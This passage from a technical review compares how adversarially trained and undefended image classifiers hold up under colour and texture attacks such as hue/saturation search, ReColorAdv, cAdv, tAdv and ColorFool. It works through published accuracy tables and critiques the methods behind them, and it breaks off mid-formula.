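The newest figures here are from 2025, and they describe models well behind the state of the art. The 2025 L-infinity-trained WideResNet has 85.5% clean accuracy and 51.0% under AutoAttack-type tests. The leader of RobustBench's L-infinity track is about 8 points better on clean images and 24 points better under attack. No ReColorAdv measurement of the leader or its close rivals was found, from 2026 or earlier, though an appendix may contain one. Given the uniform-noise result, the leader's rank is not a reliable guide to its accuracy under recolouring.

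The test is easy to run. Laidlaw and Feizi released ReColorAdv with a script that runs their CIFAR-10 attacks, and the *perceptual advex* repository on GitHub provides the attacks from the 2020 study, along with pretrained models. A tester who first reproduces the accuracy of one of those models can be more confident that a high score on a new model isn't due to a broken attack.

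## Testing with whole-image changes of hue, saturation, brightness and contrast

A whole-image hue change rotates every colour by the same angle, which can be far larger than any shift ReColorAdv allows. L-infinity training raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under ReColorAdv by about 50 points, but the two main studies of whole-image changes found no comparable benefit. In one, a search over hue and saturation reduced accuracy to 8.4% for an L-infinity-trained model and 5.7% for an undefended one. In the other, which used a milder attack, L-infinity-trained models were less accurate than undefended ones under single colour changes and under several at once.

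### Random search over hue and saturation

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, built their attack on shape bias, the human tendency to name objects by their shape rather than their colour. People would still call a purple truck a truck, so a classifier should too. The attack converts the image to HSV, with all three coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1. It then adds one number, δ_H, to the hue of every pixel and another, δ_S, to the saturation of every pixel:

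$$x_H^*=(x_H+\delta_H)\bmod 1,\qquad x_S^*=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(x_S+\delta_S),\qquad x_V^*=x_V$$

The "mod 1" wraps hue around the colour wheel, and the clipping keeps saturation between 0 (grey) and 1 (the most vivid version of the colour). Value does not change. Hosseini and Poovendran allowed any hue shift but wanted the smallest saturation shift that fools the classifier, since very grey or very vivid pictures look unnatural.

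The attack searches by trial and error, without gradients, making up to 1,000 tries numbered i = 0 to 999. On each try, it draws δ_H at random from the whole hue wheel and δ_S at random between −i/1000 and i/1000. It stops as soon as the classifier's prediction changes. The first try therefore changes only the hue. Halfway through, saturation can move by half its range, and towards the end the attack can turn a picture almost completely grey or vivid.

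Rotating the hues can change a picture's pattern of light and dark even when the value stays fixed. Value is the largest of a pixel's three RGB values, so pure yellow, (1, 1, 0), has the same value as pure blue, (0, 0, 1), although yellow looks far lighter. A classifier that fails this test therefore isn't necessarily relying on hue. Adding to the saturation, with a positive δ_S, also gives every grey pixel the same tint, because grey has no real hue and software usually stores its hue as 0, which is red.

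On CIFAR-10, Hosseini and Poovendran tested three networks:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the search |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, undefended | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Mądry's L-infinity-trained model | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16, trained with random colour shifts | 89.9% | 69.1% |

(The paper's introduction gives 8.6% for Mądry's model, a difference too small to matter.)

The L-infinity-trained model scores 2.7 points higher than the undefended one, but this gap doesn't properly measure how much robustness carries over to colour changes, because VGG16 is a plainer and older design than Mądry's wide network. Both models' accuracy is also close to zero. The search succeeded on about 94% of the images that VGG16 had classified correctly and about 90% of those that Mądry's model had. A test that both models fail on nearly every image can show that L-infinity training doesn't solve the problem,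 but it's a poor way to compare their sensitivity to colour.

The number of tries accounts for much of this severity. Suppose a classifier gets an image wrong under a fraction p of the colour shifts, and ignore the widening saturation range. The image survives 1,000 random tries with probability

$$(1-p)^{1000}$$

For p = 0.5%, that is about 0.7%. An image counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right at practically every available hue and saturation. The first try, a single random hue shift, fooled VGG16 on a little over 14% of the images. That figure is the relevant one for odd lighting or a badly calibrated camera, while the 5.7% applies to an attacker who can query the model repeatedly and keep whichever image works.

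Adjusting two numbers also lets the attacker partly choose the wrong class. A targeted version of the attack on VGG16 succeeded for 35.4% of the combinations of image and wrong class, so on average an image could be pushed into about three of the nine other classes.

Chen, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Explore the Transformation Space for Adversarial Images*, object that many of these pictures have changed too much and give a green bird as an example. Hosseini and Poovendran do rely on sample images and report no test with human viewers. On CIFAR-10 the objection seems weak, since "bird" is one of only ten broad classes and many birds are green. It would be stronger on ImageNet, where indigo bunting and goldfinch are separate classes.

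The third network in the table is better evidence against the objection. Hosseini and Poovendran trained it, without adversarial search, on the original images and copies whose hue and saturation they had shifted at random over the full range. It classified 69.1% of the images correctly after the same 1,000-try attack. Training could not have produced that result if the colour shifts destroyed the information that identifies the object. Accuracy under attack was about 60 points higher than with L-infinity training, and clean accuracy was only 3.7 points below that of the undefended VGG16.

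### Gradient steps within fixed intervals

Hsiung and colleagues replaced the random draws with gradients and added brightness, contrast and a small rotation. Each change has one parameter δ, which starts at a random point in an allowed interval [α, β] and then takes steps of a fixed size s:

$$\delta^{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{[\alpha,\beta]}\big(\delta^{t}+s\,\mathrm{sgn}(\partial L/\partial\delta^{t})\big)$$

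This is PGD applied to a single number instead of 3,072 pixel values, with L again standing for the loss. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material*, the appendix to the paper, give the intervals, which are the same for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet:

| Change | What it does to every pixel | Interval for δ |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | adds δ to the hue | −π to π (the whole wheel) |
| Saturation | multiplies the saturation by δ | 0.7 to 1.3 |
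| Brightness | adds δ to each RGB value | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Contrast | multiplies each RGB value by δ | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | turns the picture by δ | −10° to 10° |

Hue is again effectively unlimited, but saturation is limited much more tightly than in the random search. Because δ multiplies the saturation, grey pixels stay grey.

The contrast change in this study multiplies every RGB value by the same factor. Multiplying by 0.7, for example, darkens everything except pure black and turns white into light grey. Photographers' contrast controls often keep mid-grey fixed instead, making dark areas darker and light areas lighter. Because the study's brightness and contrast changes both make the whole picture lighter or darker, similar results for the two aren't independent findings.

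The printed formula clips the shifted hue to the range from 0 to 2π, whereas Hosseini and Poovendran wrap it around. If the experiments used clipping, a half-turn would have made every colour from cyan through blue and magenta the same red. Anyone reproducing the figures has to find out which operation the experiments used.

In testing, each change gets ten steps, and the step size follows the rule

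$$s=\frac{2.5\,(\beta-\alpha)}{2T}$$

where T is the number of steps. With T = 10, a hue step is 45 degrees, a brightness step is 0.05, and a saturation or contrast step is 0.075. (The appendix gives the test step size as the same as in training, where T was 7. If that refers to the value and not the rule, a hue step is about 64 degrees.) These are long steps, and the attack can easily jump past a setting that would have fooled the classifier. It stops at the first success, which helps: without early stopping, Hsiung and colleagues found success rates about 2% lower.

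### One change at a time

The CIFAR-10 results cover undefended and L-infinity-trained versions of a ResNet-50 and a WideResNet-34. The L-infinity training is Mądry-style for the ResNet-50 and TRADES for the WideResNet-34.

| Model | Clean | Hue | Saturation | Brightness | Contrast | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 95.2% | 81.8% | 94.0% | 92.1% | 93.7% | 88.1% |
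| ResNet-50, L-infinity-trained | 87.0% | 70.8% | 84.8% | 77.0% | 79.9% | 79.5% |
| WideResNet-34, undefended | 94.0% | 75.8% | 92.3% | 89.1% | 91.3% | 87.4% |
| WideResNet-34, TRADES | 84.9% | 65.7% | 82.7% | 69.7% | 70.7% | 77.5% |

Carry-over is negative in every column. Under hue changes, it is −11.0 points for the ResNet-50 and −10.1 for the WideResNet. But the L-infinity-trained models were already 8.2 and 9.1 points behind on clean images, so most of the hue gap existed before any colour change.

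Attack success rates remove that head start, because Hsiung and colleagues counted only images that the model had classified correctly before the attack:

| Model | Hue | Saturation | Brightness | Contrast | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 14.4% | 1.4% | 3.3% | 1.6% | 8.0% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity-trained | 19.3% | 2.6% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 9.3% |
| WideResNet-34, undefended | 19.7% | 1.8% | 5.3% | 2.9% | 7.6% |
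| WideResNet-34, TRADES | 23.0% | 2.6% | 18.2% | 16.9% | 9.5% |

The attack succeeds three to six times as often on the L-infinity-trained models when it changes brightness or contrast, the largest relative differences among the four changes. For hue, the difference is only three to five percentage points. L-infinity training seems to make CIFAR-10 classifiers much more sensitive to brightness and contrast, but only slightly more sensitive to hue. Combining all four changes into a single measure of colour robustness would hide this.

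Two other L-infinity-trained WideResNets were also less accurate under brightness changes than the undefended WideResNet, which had an accuracy of 89.1%. The one trained with friendly adversarial training, which uses less extreme attacked images, had an accuracy of 73.1%. The one trained with adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs, had an accuracy of 68.3%.

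The hue figures are less reliable than the brightness figures. The gradient attack fooled the undefended ResNet-50 on 14.4% of its correctly classified images, about the success rate that Hosseini and Poovendran got on VGG16 from one random hue. Even allowing for the different networks, ten optimized steps should succeed much more often than one random draw. One run of ten steps tries at most eleven hues, whereas Hosseini and Poovendran used up to 1,000 random draws over a wider saturation range. This is probably the main reason their attack left a Mądry-trained model with 8.4% accuracy while the gradient attack left a different one with 70.8%. The 81.8% and 70.8% figures are upper bounds on accuracy, and a stronger attack might lower them considerably.

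#### ImageNet and house numbers

On ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues tested three ResNet-50s. Fast adversarial training is a cheaper form of L-infinity training.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Clean | Hue | Saturation | Brightness | Contrast | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.1% | 50.9% | 72.5% | 69.2% | 71.8% | 68.2% |
| L-infinity-trained (Mądry) | 62.4% | 38.1% | 58.4% | 53.6% | 55.9% | 51.0% |
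| L-infinity-trained (fast) | 53.8% | 27.8% | 48.0% | 42.0% | 44.0% | 38.6% |

The first two models are 13.7 points apart on clean images and 12.8 points apart under hue changes, so the absolute gap narrows slightly. However, the undefended model retains a larger share of its clean accuracy, 67% against 61%. Either comparison alone could give the wrong impression of what L-infinity training did.

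The models differ less under brightness and contrast changes on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The brightness attack succeeds on 9.5% of the images that the undefended model classifies correctly and 14.6% of those that the Mądry-trained model classifies correctly, a ratio of about 1.5, compared with 3.5 for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50s. L-infinity training on ImageNet usually uses half the perturbation budget used on CIFAR-10, which may partly explain the smaller difference.

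Hue changes cause many more errors on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Even for the undefended network, the attack success rate rises from 14.4% on CIFAR-10 to 34.3% on ImageNet. ImageNet has separate classes for lemons and oranges, so some hue changes make an object look more like a different class. The correct label for those images is unclear, and some of the measured errors may be reasonable.

SVHN, a collection of digits from photographs of house numbers, avoids that difficulty because a digit's class does not depend on its colour. Hue changes reduce accuracy only slightly, from 95.4% to 93.3% for the undefended WideResNet and from 90.3% to 87.3% for TRADES. Brightness changes reduce the undefended network's accuracy only to 92.2%, but they reduce that of TRADES to 77.2%. The weakness to brightness changes therefore appears even where colour carries no information about the class.

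### Several changes combined

The result of applying several changes to the same image can depend on their order, and five changes have 120 possible orders. For example, adding 0.2 to a pixel value of 0.5 and then multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.49, while multiplying first gives 0.55. Clipping adds to the difference because it sets all values above 1 to 1, and later changes cannot restore the lost detail.

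Hsiung and colleagues let the attack learn the order from gradients. It keeps a square table of weights Z, in which z_{ij} says how strongly the attack favours putting change j in position i, and each row and column adds up to 1. The gradient can't choose between whole orders directly, so the attack builds a blended image. At each position i, it applies every change A_j to the image so far and mixes the results in proportion to their weights:

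$$x^{i}=\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_{ij}\,A_j(x^{i-1};\,\delta_j)$$

The gradient of the loss on the final blend shows which weights to raise. After each update, the attack rescales the table so that each row and column adds up to 1 again, and a standard assignment method converts the table into a single order. The attack uses the blend only to choose this order. To attack the classifier, it then applies the changes one at a time, taking ten gradient steps on each, and can revise the order up to five times.

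With hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation all in play, accuracy fell much further than under any single change:

| Dataset and model | Clean | Five changes, random order | Five changes, learned order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, undefended | 95.2% | 59.7% | 44.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, L-infinity-trained | 87.0% | 31.5% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34, undefended | 94.0% | 46.0% | 29.9% |
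| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34, TRADES | 84.9% | 16.6% | 8.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, undefended | 76.1% | 31.2% | 20.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, L-infinity-trained | 62.4% | 14.0% | 9.0% |
| SVHN, WideResNet-34, undefended | 95.4% | 78.5% | 68.7% |
| SVHN, WideResNet-34, TRADES | 90.3% | 47.3% | 34.7% |

(A second table in the paper gives 21.1% for the undefended ImageNet model under the same five changes. The reported scatter of one point covers the difference.)

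When the order of the changes is learned, carry-over is −22.9 points for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, −21.8 for the WideResNet and −34.0 on SVHN. The clean-accuracy gaps are 8.2, 9.1 and 5.1 points, so they account for less than half of the carry-over in each case. On ImageNet, the carry-over of −11.6 points is slightly smaller than the clean-accuracy gap, but the L-infinity-trained model retains only 14% of its clean accuracy, while the undefended model retains 27%.

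Rotation isn't a colour change, so including it makes the comparison somewhat less clear. It can't be the main cause of the difference between the models on CIFAR-10, because rotation alone succeeded about as often on the undefended models as on the L-infinity-trained ones. It could still make the colour changes more effective when combined with them, and the CIFAR-10 tables have no result for the four colour changes without rotation.

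On ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues added the changes one by one. The undefended ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 50.9% under hue alone to 45.8% with saturation added, then to 33.4% with rotation, 25.8% with brightness and 21.1% with contrast. The Mądry-trained model's accuracy was 11 to 13 points lower at every stage where figures are available for both models.

#### Checks on the optimizer

An attack that happened to be weaker against undefended models could distort this comparison. Hsiung and colleagues ran a useful check by adjusting all the parameters at once instead of one change at a time. This version was much less effective. In learned order, its success rate against TRADES on CIFAR-10 was 58.3%, down from 90.5%, and against the undefended WideResNet it was 38.8%, down from 68.3%. For the ResNet-50s, the new rates were 46.3% for the L-infinity-trained model and 30.9% for the undefended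 one. Success rates changed by up to 32 points, but the undefended model still had the lower rate in both pairs. The direction of the result is therefore fairly believable, but the exact accuracies are much less so.

They also compared the attack with a grid search, which tries evenly spaced settings, and found that gradients did better with less computation when all five changes were active. A grid grows quickly with the number of changes, and ten settings for each of five changes make 100,000 pictures. For hue alone, trying every setting in one-degree steps takes only 360 pictures per image, needs no gradients and can't miss a wide range of hues that cause errors. This makes it a better hue test for a single model than the ten-step attack.

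#### Adding L-infinity noise reverses the sign

Many of the combined results in the two documents by Hsiung and colleagues include an L-infinity attack at the usual budget. Every undefended CIFAR-10 model then falls to 0.0%, so L-infinity training comes out ahead again:

| CIFAR-10 model | Hue + saturation + L-infinity | Brightness + contrast + L-infinity | All five + L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
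| ResNet-50, undefended | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity-trained | 30.8% | 19.1% | 3.7% |
| WideResNet-34, TRADES | 30.0% | 10.1% | 1.5% |

These numbers shouldn't count as evidence that L-infinity training protects against colour changes, because the noise alone is enough to defeat the undefended models. Comparing results within a row shows the added effect of the colour changes. The ResNet-50 had 53.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD alone and TRADES had 55.8%. Changing the brightness as well lowered those accuracies by 34 and 46 percentage points.

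The order of the attacks matters here too. On ImageNet, combining a contrast change with L-infinity noise succeeded on 58.2% of the images that the Mądry-trained model had classified correctly if the contrast change came first, and on 48.8% if the noise came first. The model resists noise less well after a picture has been made lighter or darker.

#### Bounded recolouring doesn't predict these results

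One classifier in the study, a ResNet-50 from the perceptual adversarial training of Laidlaw and colleagues, allows a direct comparison with ReColorAdv. It is apparently the same one that had 71.0% accuracy under ReColorAdv, since its clean accuracy is 82.4% in both papers. Its accuracy was 64.3% under the hue attack and 17.5% under the five changes in learned order, where the Mądry-trained ResNet-50 had 21.3% and the undefended ResNet-50 had 44.2%. An undefended ResNet-50 had only 0.4% under ReColorAdv. Perceptual training thus raised accuracy by about 70 points under bounded recolouring but lowered it by about 27 points under the five whole-image changes, so high accuracy under ReColorAdv is a poor guide to accuracy under changes of hue, brightness and contrast.

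### Colour matrices and per-pixel HSV changes

Other colour attacks lie between a slider and ReColorAdv. Chen and colleagues, at the University of California, Davis, change colours directly in RGB with a matrix. Each pixel p, written as its three colour values on the 0 to 1 scale, becomes

$$p' = A\,p + b$$

where A is a 3 × 3 matrix and b adds a constant to each channel. That makes 12 adjustable numbers for the whole image. Brightness and contrast, as Hsiung and colleagues define them, are special cases: an equal constant in every channel gives the first, and a multiple of the identity matrix gives the second. A general matrix can also feed the red channel into the green one, so it can produce tints and colour swaps that no brightness setting can.

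The attack can also divide the picture by colour. It assigns each pixel to the nearest of 8 or 16 reference colours and gives each group its own matrix. With 16 groups, the attacker has 192 numbers to adjust. Similar colours still mostly change together, though two nearly identical shades can end up in different groups.

Chen and colleagues measure image quality with the structural similarity index, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. In white-box, targeted attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, successful adversarial images had an average index of 0.85 with one matrix for the whole image and 0.94 with 16 matrices. A uniform change can therefore fool the network, but it usually has to be more visible.

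Chen and colleagues' results for models trained on Lp attacks are much weaker evidence. They tested the retrained networks with transfer attacks, using images generated by attacking the original network. The attack also combined 16 colour matrices with small changes of position and shape, so it doesn't isolate the effect of colour. The confidence setting determines how far the target class's score must exceed the true class's score on the original network, and attacks with higher settings usually transfer better.

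| Training data for the new network | Clean | Attack at confidence 0 | Attack at confidence 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 77.1% | 68.6% | 29.4% |
| With random colour matrices | 78.7% | 68.7% | 30.6% |
| With L-infinity attacks, budget 0.05 | 73.8% | 65.9% | 34.9% |
| With L2 attacks, budget 0.2 | 77.3% | 71.3% | 26.0% |
| With colour-matrix attacks | 75.6% | 79.7% | 50.9% |

Compared with clean retraining, the L-infinity version lost 2.7 points at the lower confidence and gained 5.5 at the higher one, while the L2 version gained 2.8 and lost 3.4. The 900 attacked pictures came from only 100 photographs, each aimed at nine wrong classes, so differences of this size could easily be chance. In the last row, the network was more accurate on attacked pictures than on the clean test set, presumably because those 100 photographs were easier than average.

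Chen and colleagues also added ready-made adversarial images to the training set only once, whereas Mądry and colleagues generated new ones against the current network throughout training. These numbers neither contradict nor confirm the negative carry-over that Hsiung and colleagues measured.

The 2023 version of the unforeseen-adversaries benchmark by Kang and colleagues contains an attack called HSV, which is easy to confuse with the random search. It converts the image to HSV and runs PGD on the HSV coordinates, with a Gaussian filter that smooths the result. Each pixel therefore has its own change, and neighbouring pixels tend to change together. A red car could turn slightly orange at one end and slightly purple at the other, which is impossible with a single hue shift applied to the whole image.

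| HSV attack | Steps | Step size | Low budget | Medium budget | High budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50 | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The budgets are L-infinity limits on the attack's variables. The largest allows a hue change of 18 degrees if hue runs from 0 to 1, or less than 3 degrees if hue is in radians. Both are much smaller than the 180 degrees that Hsiung and colleagues allow in each direction. The attack is more like ReColorAdv than a whole-image shift.

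The benchmark's released code includes an HSV attack, but HSV is one of eleven extra attacks, and the headline score covers only the eight core attacks. The accuracy tables list each core attack individually and omit HSV. A good headline score is therefore no evidence of robustness to HSV changes.

### Training on the changes themselves

The VGG16 with random colour shifts suggests that adding the changes to the training data is a simple remedy. Hsiung and colleagues took this further with generalized adversarial training, in which they continued training L-infinity-trained models on images altered by their combined attack, including noise. Under the five changes in learned order, the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 then had 66.0% accuracy instead of 21.3%, and the ImageNet ResNet-50 had 38.9% instead of 9.0%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by 4.7 points and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 49.2%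 to 38.7%. The ImageNet model lost 2.4 points of clean accuracy and 8.0 points under AutoAttack.

Random changes gave mixed results in the same study. Hsiung and colleagues made a CIFAR-10 training set with random settings and random orders, and then ran ordinary adversarial training on it. The outcome depended heavily on the starting point:

| WideResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Five changes, learned order |
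|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no colour changes in training | 84.9% | 8.1% |
| Random changes, starting from TRADES | 85.4% | 47.5% |
| Random changes, starting from an undefended model | 88.1% | 28.5% |
| Random changes, starting from scratch | 84.9% | 12.6% |
| Generalized adversarial training | 83.4% | 67.8% |

When training started from a TRADES model, random changes produced about two thirds of the full method's improvement, with no loss of clean accuracy. They produced almost none of it when training started from scratch, and the resulting model was still well behind the undefended WideResNet at 29.9%.

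Chen and colleagues found practically no benefit from random colour matrices, while Hosseini and Poovendran gained more than 60 points from random hue and saturation shifts. The experiments differ in how closely the training matched the test. Hosseini and Poovendran trained on the full range of hue and saturation changes, the same two properties that the attack altered. Chen and colleagues trained with one matrix for the whole image, adding random numbers between 0 and 0.25 to its entries, and then tested against 16 optimized matrices plus changes of shape. Random colour augmentation can work very well against a known type of colour change, but it may not protect against an attack with more freedom.

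## Testing with learned colourisation and texture transfer: cAdv and tAdv

cAdv recolours an image using a neural network trained to colour black-and-white photographs, so it can turn a red umbrella green without also changing the red coat beside it, which a bounded recolouring or a whole-image shift can't do. tAdv gives an object the texture of another class. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) introduced both attacks in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* and tested them on one adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, using images made by attacking an undefended ResNet-50. The success rate was 10.0% to 19.4% for cAdv and 2.1% to 6.9% for tAdv, compared with about 1.4% for two small-perturbation attacks. These are transfer rates, and nobody seems to have published a white-box test of either attack on an Lp-trained model.

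### How cAdv chooses colours

cAdv works in CIELAB, a relative of CIELUV whose colour coordinates are a (from green to red) and b (from blue to yellow). Its colourisation network takes three inputs: the lightness of every pixel, X_L, a few colour hints, X_ab, and a mask, M, that marks where the hints are. In normal use, a person clicks on the umbrella and picks red, and the network colours the whole umbrella. cAdv optimizes the hints and the mask instead:

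$$M^*, X_{ab}^* = \arg\min_{M,\,X_{ab}} J_{adv}\big(F(C(X_L, X_{ab}, M;\theta)),\, t\big)$$

C is the colourisation network, whose weights θ stay fixed. F is the classifier under attack, t is the target class, and J_adv is the cross-entropy loss for that class.

A free choice of hints could produce a purple road, which anyone would notice. Bhattad and colleagues therefore start the search from true colours in the places where a wrong colour would stand out:

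1. They smooth the image's a and b values with a Gaussian filter and sort the pixels into eight clusters of similar colour.
2. The colourisation network gives a probability for each possible colour at each pixel. The entropy of these probabilities is low where one colour is much the likeliest, as on a road, and high where many are plausible, as on an umbrella. They average it over each cluster.
3. They take 50 hints from the original colours, at points in the k clusters with the lowest entropy.
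4. The Adam optimizer, with a learning rate of 0.0001, adjusts hints and mask until the classifier outputs the target class and its confidence changes by no more than 0.05 between steps.

In cAdv₄, k is 4, the setting its developers recommend. A smaller k leaves more of the picture free to change colour, while cAdv₈ takes hints from every cluster. The low-entropy clusters roughly keep their true colours because the hints start at those colours, but the formula allows the optimizer to change them.

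Bhattad and colleagues also changed the colourisation network's weights instead of its hints. The resulting colours were unrealistic but seemed related to the target class. Images targeted at "golf cart" turned green all over, like a golf course, and a grey road turned blue when the target was tench, a fish.

cAdv isolates colour better than ReColorAdv does. Its network receives the original lightness and predicts only a and b, so a classifier that sees only greyscale images should be almost immune. ReColorAdv cut the accuracy of such a classifier to 4.1%.

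### How tAdv transfers texture

tAdv changes the pixels directly and measures texture with VGG-19, an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Each layer of VGG-19 produces a stack of feature maps, and each map records where in the picture some pattern occurs. A Gram matrix multiplies pairs of these maps position by position and adds up the products. A large entry means that two patterns tend to occur in the same places. The sum discards where those places are, so the matrix describes texture and ignores layout.

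Style transfer usually compares maps within one layer. Bhattad and colleagues found that pairing adjacent layers gave more natural pictures:

$$G_{ij}^{m,n}(I)=\sum_p f_{i,p}^{m}(I)\;U\!f_{j,p}^{n}(I)$$

Here f_i^m is map i of layer m, f_j^n is map j of the next, coarser layer n, U enlarges the coarser map to match, and p runs over positions. The texture loss compares the victim image I_v with a texture source I_t:

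$$L_t(I_v,I_t)=\sum_{(m,n)}\frac{1}{C^2}\sum_{ij}\frac{\big(G_{ij}^{m,n}(I_v)-G_{ij}^{m,n}(I_t)\big)^2}{\mathrm{std}\big(G_{ij}^{m,n}(I_v)\big)}$$

C is the number of maps in layer n, and the division by the standard deviation is meant to stop the photograph from turning into a painting. The full objective adds a classification loss:

$$L_{tAdv}=\alpha\,L_t(I_v,I_t)+\beta\,J_{adv}(F(I_v),t)$$

The main settings are α = 250 and β = 0.001. The texture source is the target-class image closest to the victim image in feature space, because a random source leaves visible artefacts. The L-BFGS optimizer runs for one round of 14 steps or for up to three rounds, stopping early if the classifier's confidence in the target class exceeds 0.9. In the attack's name, the superscript is the number of rounds and the subscript is α, so the main version is tAdv¹₂₅₀.

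The classifier under attack may have very little effect on the images tAdv produces. With β = 0, which removes the classifier from the objective, the images still reached the target class in 25.0% of cases at α = 250 and 99.61% at α = 500. However, the published rows for β = 0 and β = 0.0001 are identical at α = 500, 750 and 1,000, which looks like a copying error. If the figures are right, a tester who switches classifiers will get almost the same adversarial images, because VGG-19's texture features determine them.

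cAdv and tAdv both had targeted white-box success rates of at least 97.99% against undefended ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19 models.

The changes far exceed the usual Lp budgets. The average L-infinity distance was 0.43 to 0.49 for cAdv and 0.20 to 0.32 for tAdv, compared with the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, or 0.016. Bhattad and colleagues report L2 distances between 0.04 and 0.10, which must be on a different scale from the usual budget of 3, because an L2 distance can never be smaller than the L-infinity distance of the same change. If they are root mean squares over all pixel values, the ordinary L2 distances at 224 by 224 pixels are about 16 to 38.

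### What happened on the adversarially trained ResNet-152

Bhattad and colleagues took images from ten clearly different ImageNet classes, such as tarantula, umbrella and pretzel, used them to attack a ResNet-50, and tested the resulting images on two other networks. Their table lists the undefended ResNet-152 first, then the adversarially trained one, then user-preference scores. BIM, the basic iterative method, is essentially PGD without the random start.

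| Attack on the ResNet-50 | Undefended ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 1.08% | 1.38% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.08% | 1.38% |
| StAdv | 4.13% | 1.39% |
| cAdv₁ | 12.06% | 11.62% |
| cAdv₂ | 17.39% | 19.4% |
| cAdv₄ | 14.13% | 12.5% |
| cAdv₈ | 6.52% | 10.04% |
| tAdv¹₂₅₀ | 10.9% | 2.10% |
| tAdv³₂₅₀ | 15.21% | 4.6% |
| tAdv¹₁₀₀₀ | 19.12% | 5.59% |
| tAdv³₁₀₀₀ | 22.28% | 6.94% |

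Adversarial training cut tAdv's success rate by a factor of three to five. It left cAdv's roughly unchanged, slightly lower in two settings and slightly higher in two others. Bhattad and colleagues describe cAdv's changes as smooth and tAdv's as fine-grained, which may help explain the difference.

Tianyuan Zhang supplied the adversarially trained network, and Bhattad and colleagues don't state its norm, budget or clean accuracy. It is probably an Lp-trained model.

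It is also unclear what counts as success. The table's caption calls the figures misclassification rates, which would include every wrong class, but they more likely count only hits on the target class. Both attacks aim at a target, and the text describes them as more transferable "for targeted attacks". The same table gives 1.20% for Hosseini and Poovendran's random hue and saturation search on the ResNet-50, which the text calls a targeted rate. An untargeted rate would be far higher. In *ColorFool*, Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019) measured 88.9% for the same search on an ImageNet ResNet-50 when any change of prediction counted. If the ResNet-152 columns also count only the target class, a success rate of 12.5% doesn't mean that the network classified the other 87.5% of images correctly, since it may have assigned some of them to a wrong class other than the target.

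The sample was probably small, too, because several of the percentages match counts out of the same small total. For the adversarially trained network, 12.5%, 19.4% and 6.94% are 9, 14 and 5 out of 72. For the undefended one, 14.13%, 17.39% and 6.52% are 13, 16 and 6 out of 92. Not every figure fits, and Bhattad and colleagues don't mention such counts. With samples of that size, a rate of 12% to 14% would have a standard error of about four points. The differences for cAdv, at most 3.5 points, would then be noise. The differences for tAdv are 9 to 15 points and all in the same direction, so they are harder to dismiss as noise.

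Even a real drop for tAdv wouldn't prove that adversarial training makes a classifier resist texture changes. The two undefended networks share an architecture family and a training method, so they probably make similar mistakes, and an image that fools one is likely to fool the other. The adversarially trained network differs more from the ResNet-50, and Mądry and colleagues' model likewise looked far more robust to images made on an undefended copy than to a white-box attack. cAdv's result is more informative because the adversarially trained network did no better even with the advantage of being unlike the attacked one.

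A white-box test needs little new code, since Bhattad and colleagues released theirs. The tester replaces F with the Lp-trained model, counts any wrong class as a success, and draws images from the whole test set instead of ten classes. The tester also limits the number of search steps, because the published cAdv search stops only when the model outputs the target class, which a robust model may never do.

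### Later transfer tests

More recent papers use cAdv and tAdv as baselines for new attacks, again by transfer. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes tests on ViT-B-CvSt, an adversarially trained vision transformer. It reports success rates of 20.6% for cAdv, 11.3% for tAdv and 31.2% for ColorFool, the attack by Shamsabadi and colleagues.

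Figures like these often include images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. *Natural Color Fool* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports results for clean images in a separate row. On its 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, the "success rate" with no attack was 7.5% on a ResNet-50 and 16.1% on a ResNet-18. If Jiang and colleagues count in the same way, the transformer's clean error is probably no higher than the 11.3% for tAdv. In that case, cAdv added at least nine percentage points of error, while tAdv may have added almost none. As in 2019, the colour attack transfers better than the texture attack to an adversarially trained model.

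Yuan and colleagues also attacked defended models, with average success rates of 27.9% for cAdv and 34.8% for ColorFool. The defences include JPEG compression, greyscale conversion and five networks trained on adversarial examples, so these averages don't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

### ColorFool on a defended CIFAR-10 model

ColorFool keeps lightness fixed as cAdv does, but it needs neither gradients nor a colourisation network. It divides the image into regions with a segmentation model and treats four kinds of region as sensitive: people, vegetation, water and sky. People keep their colours. The other three may change only within a range that looks natural for them, so grass stays some sort of green. Everything else can take any colour. On trial n of at most N, the attack shifts region S_k by

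$$\dot S_k=\gamma(S_k)+\frac{n}{N}\,[0,\;N_k^a,\;N_k^b]^T$$

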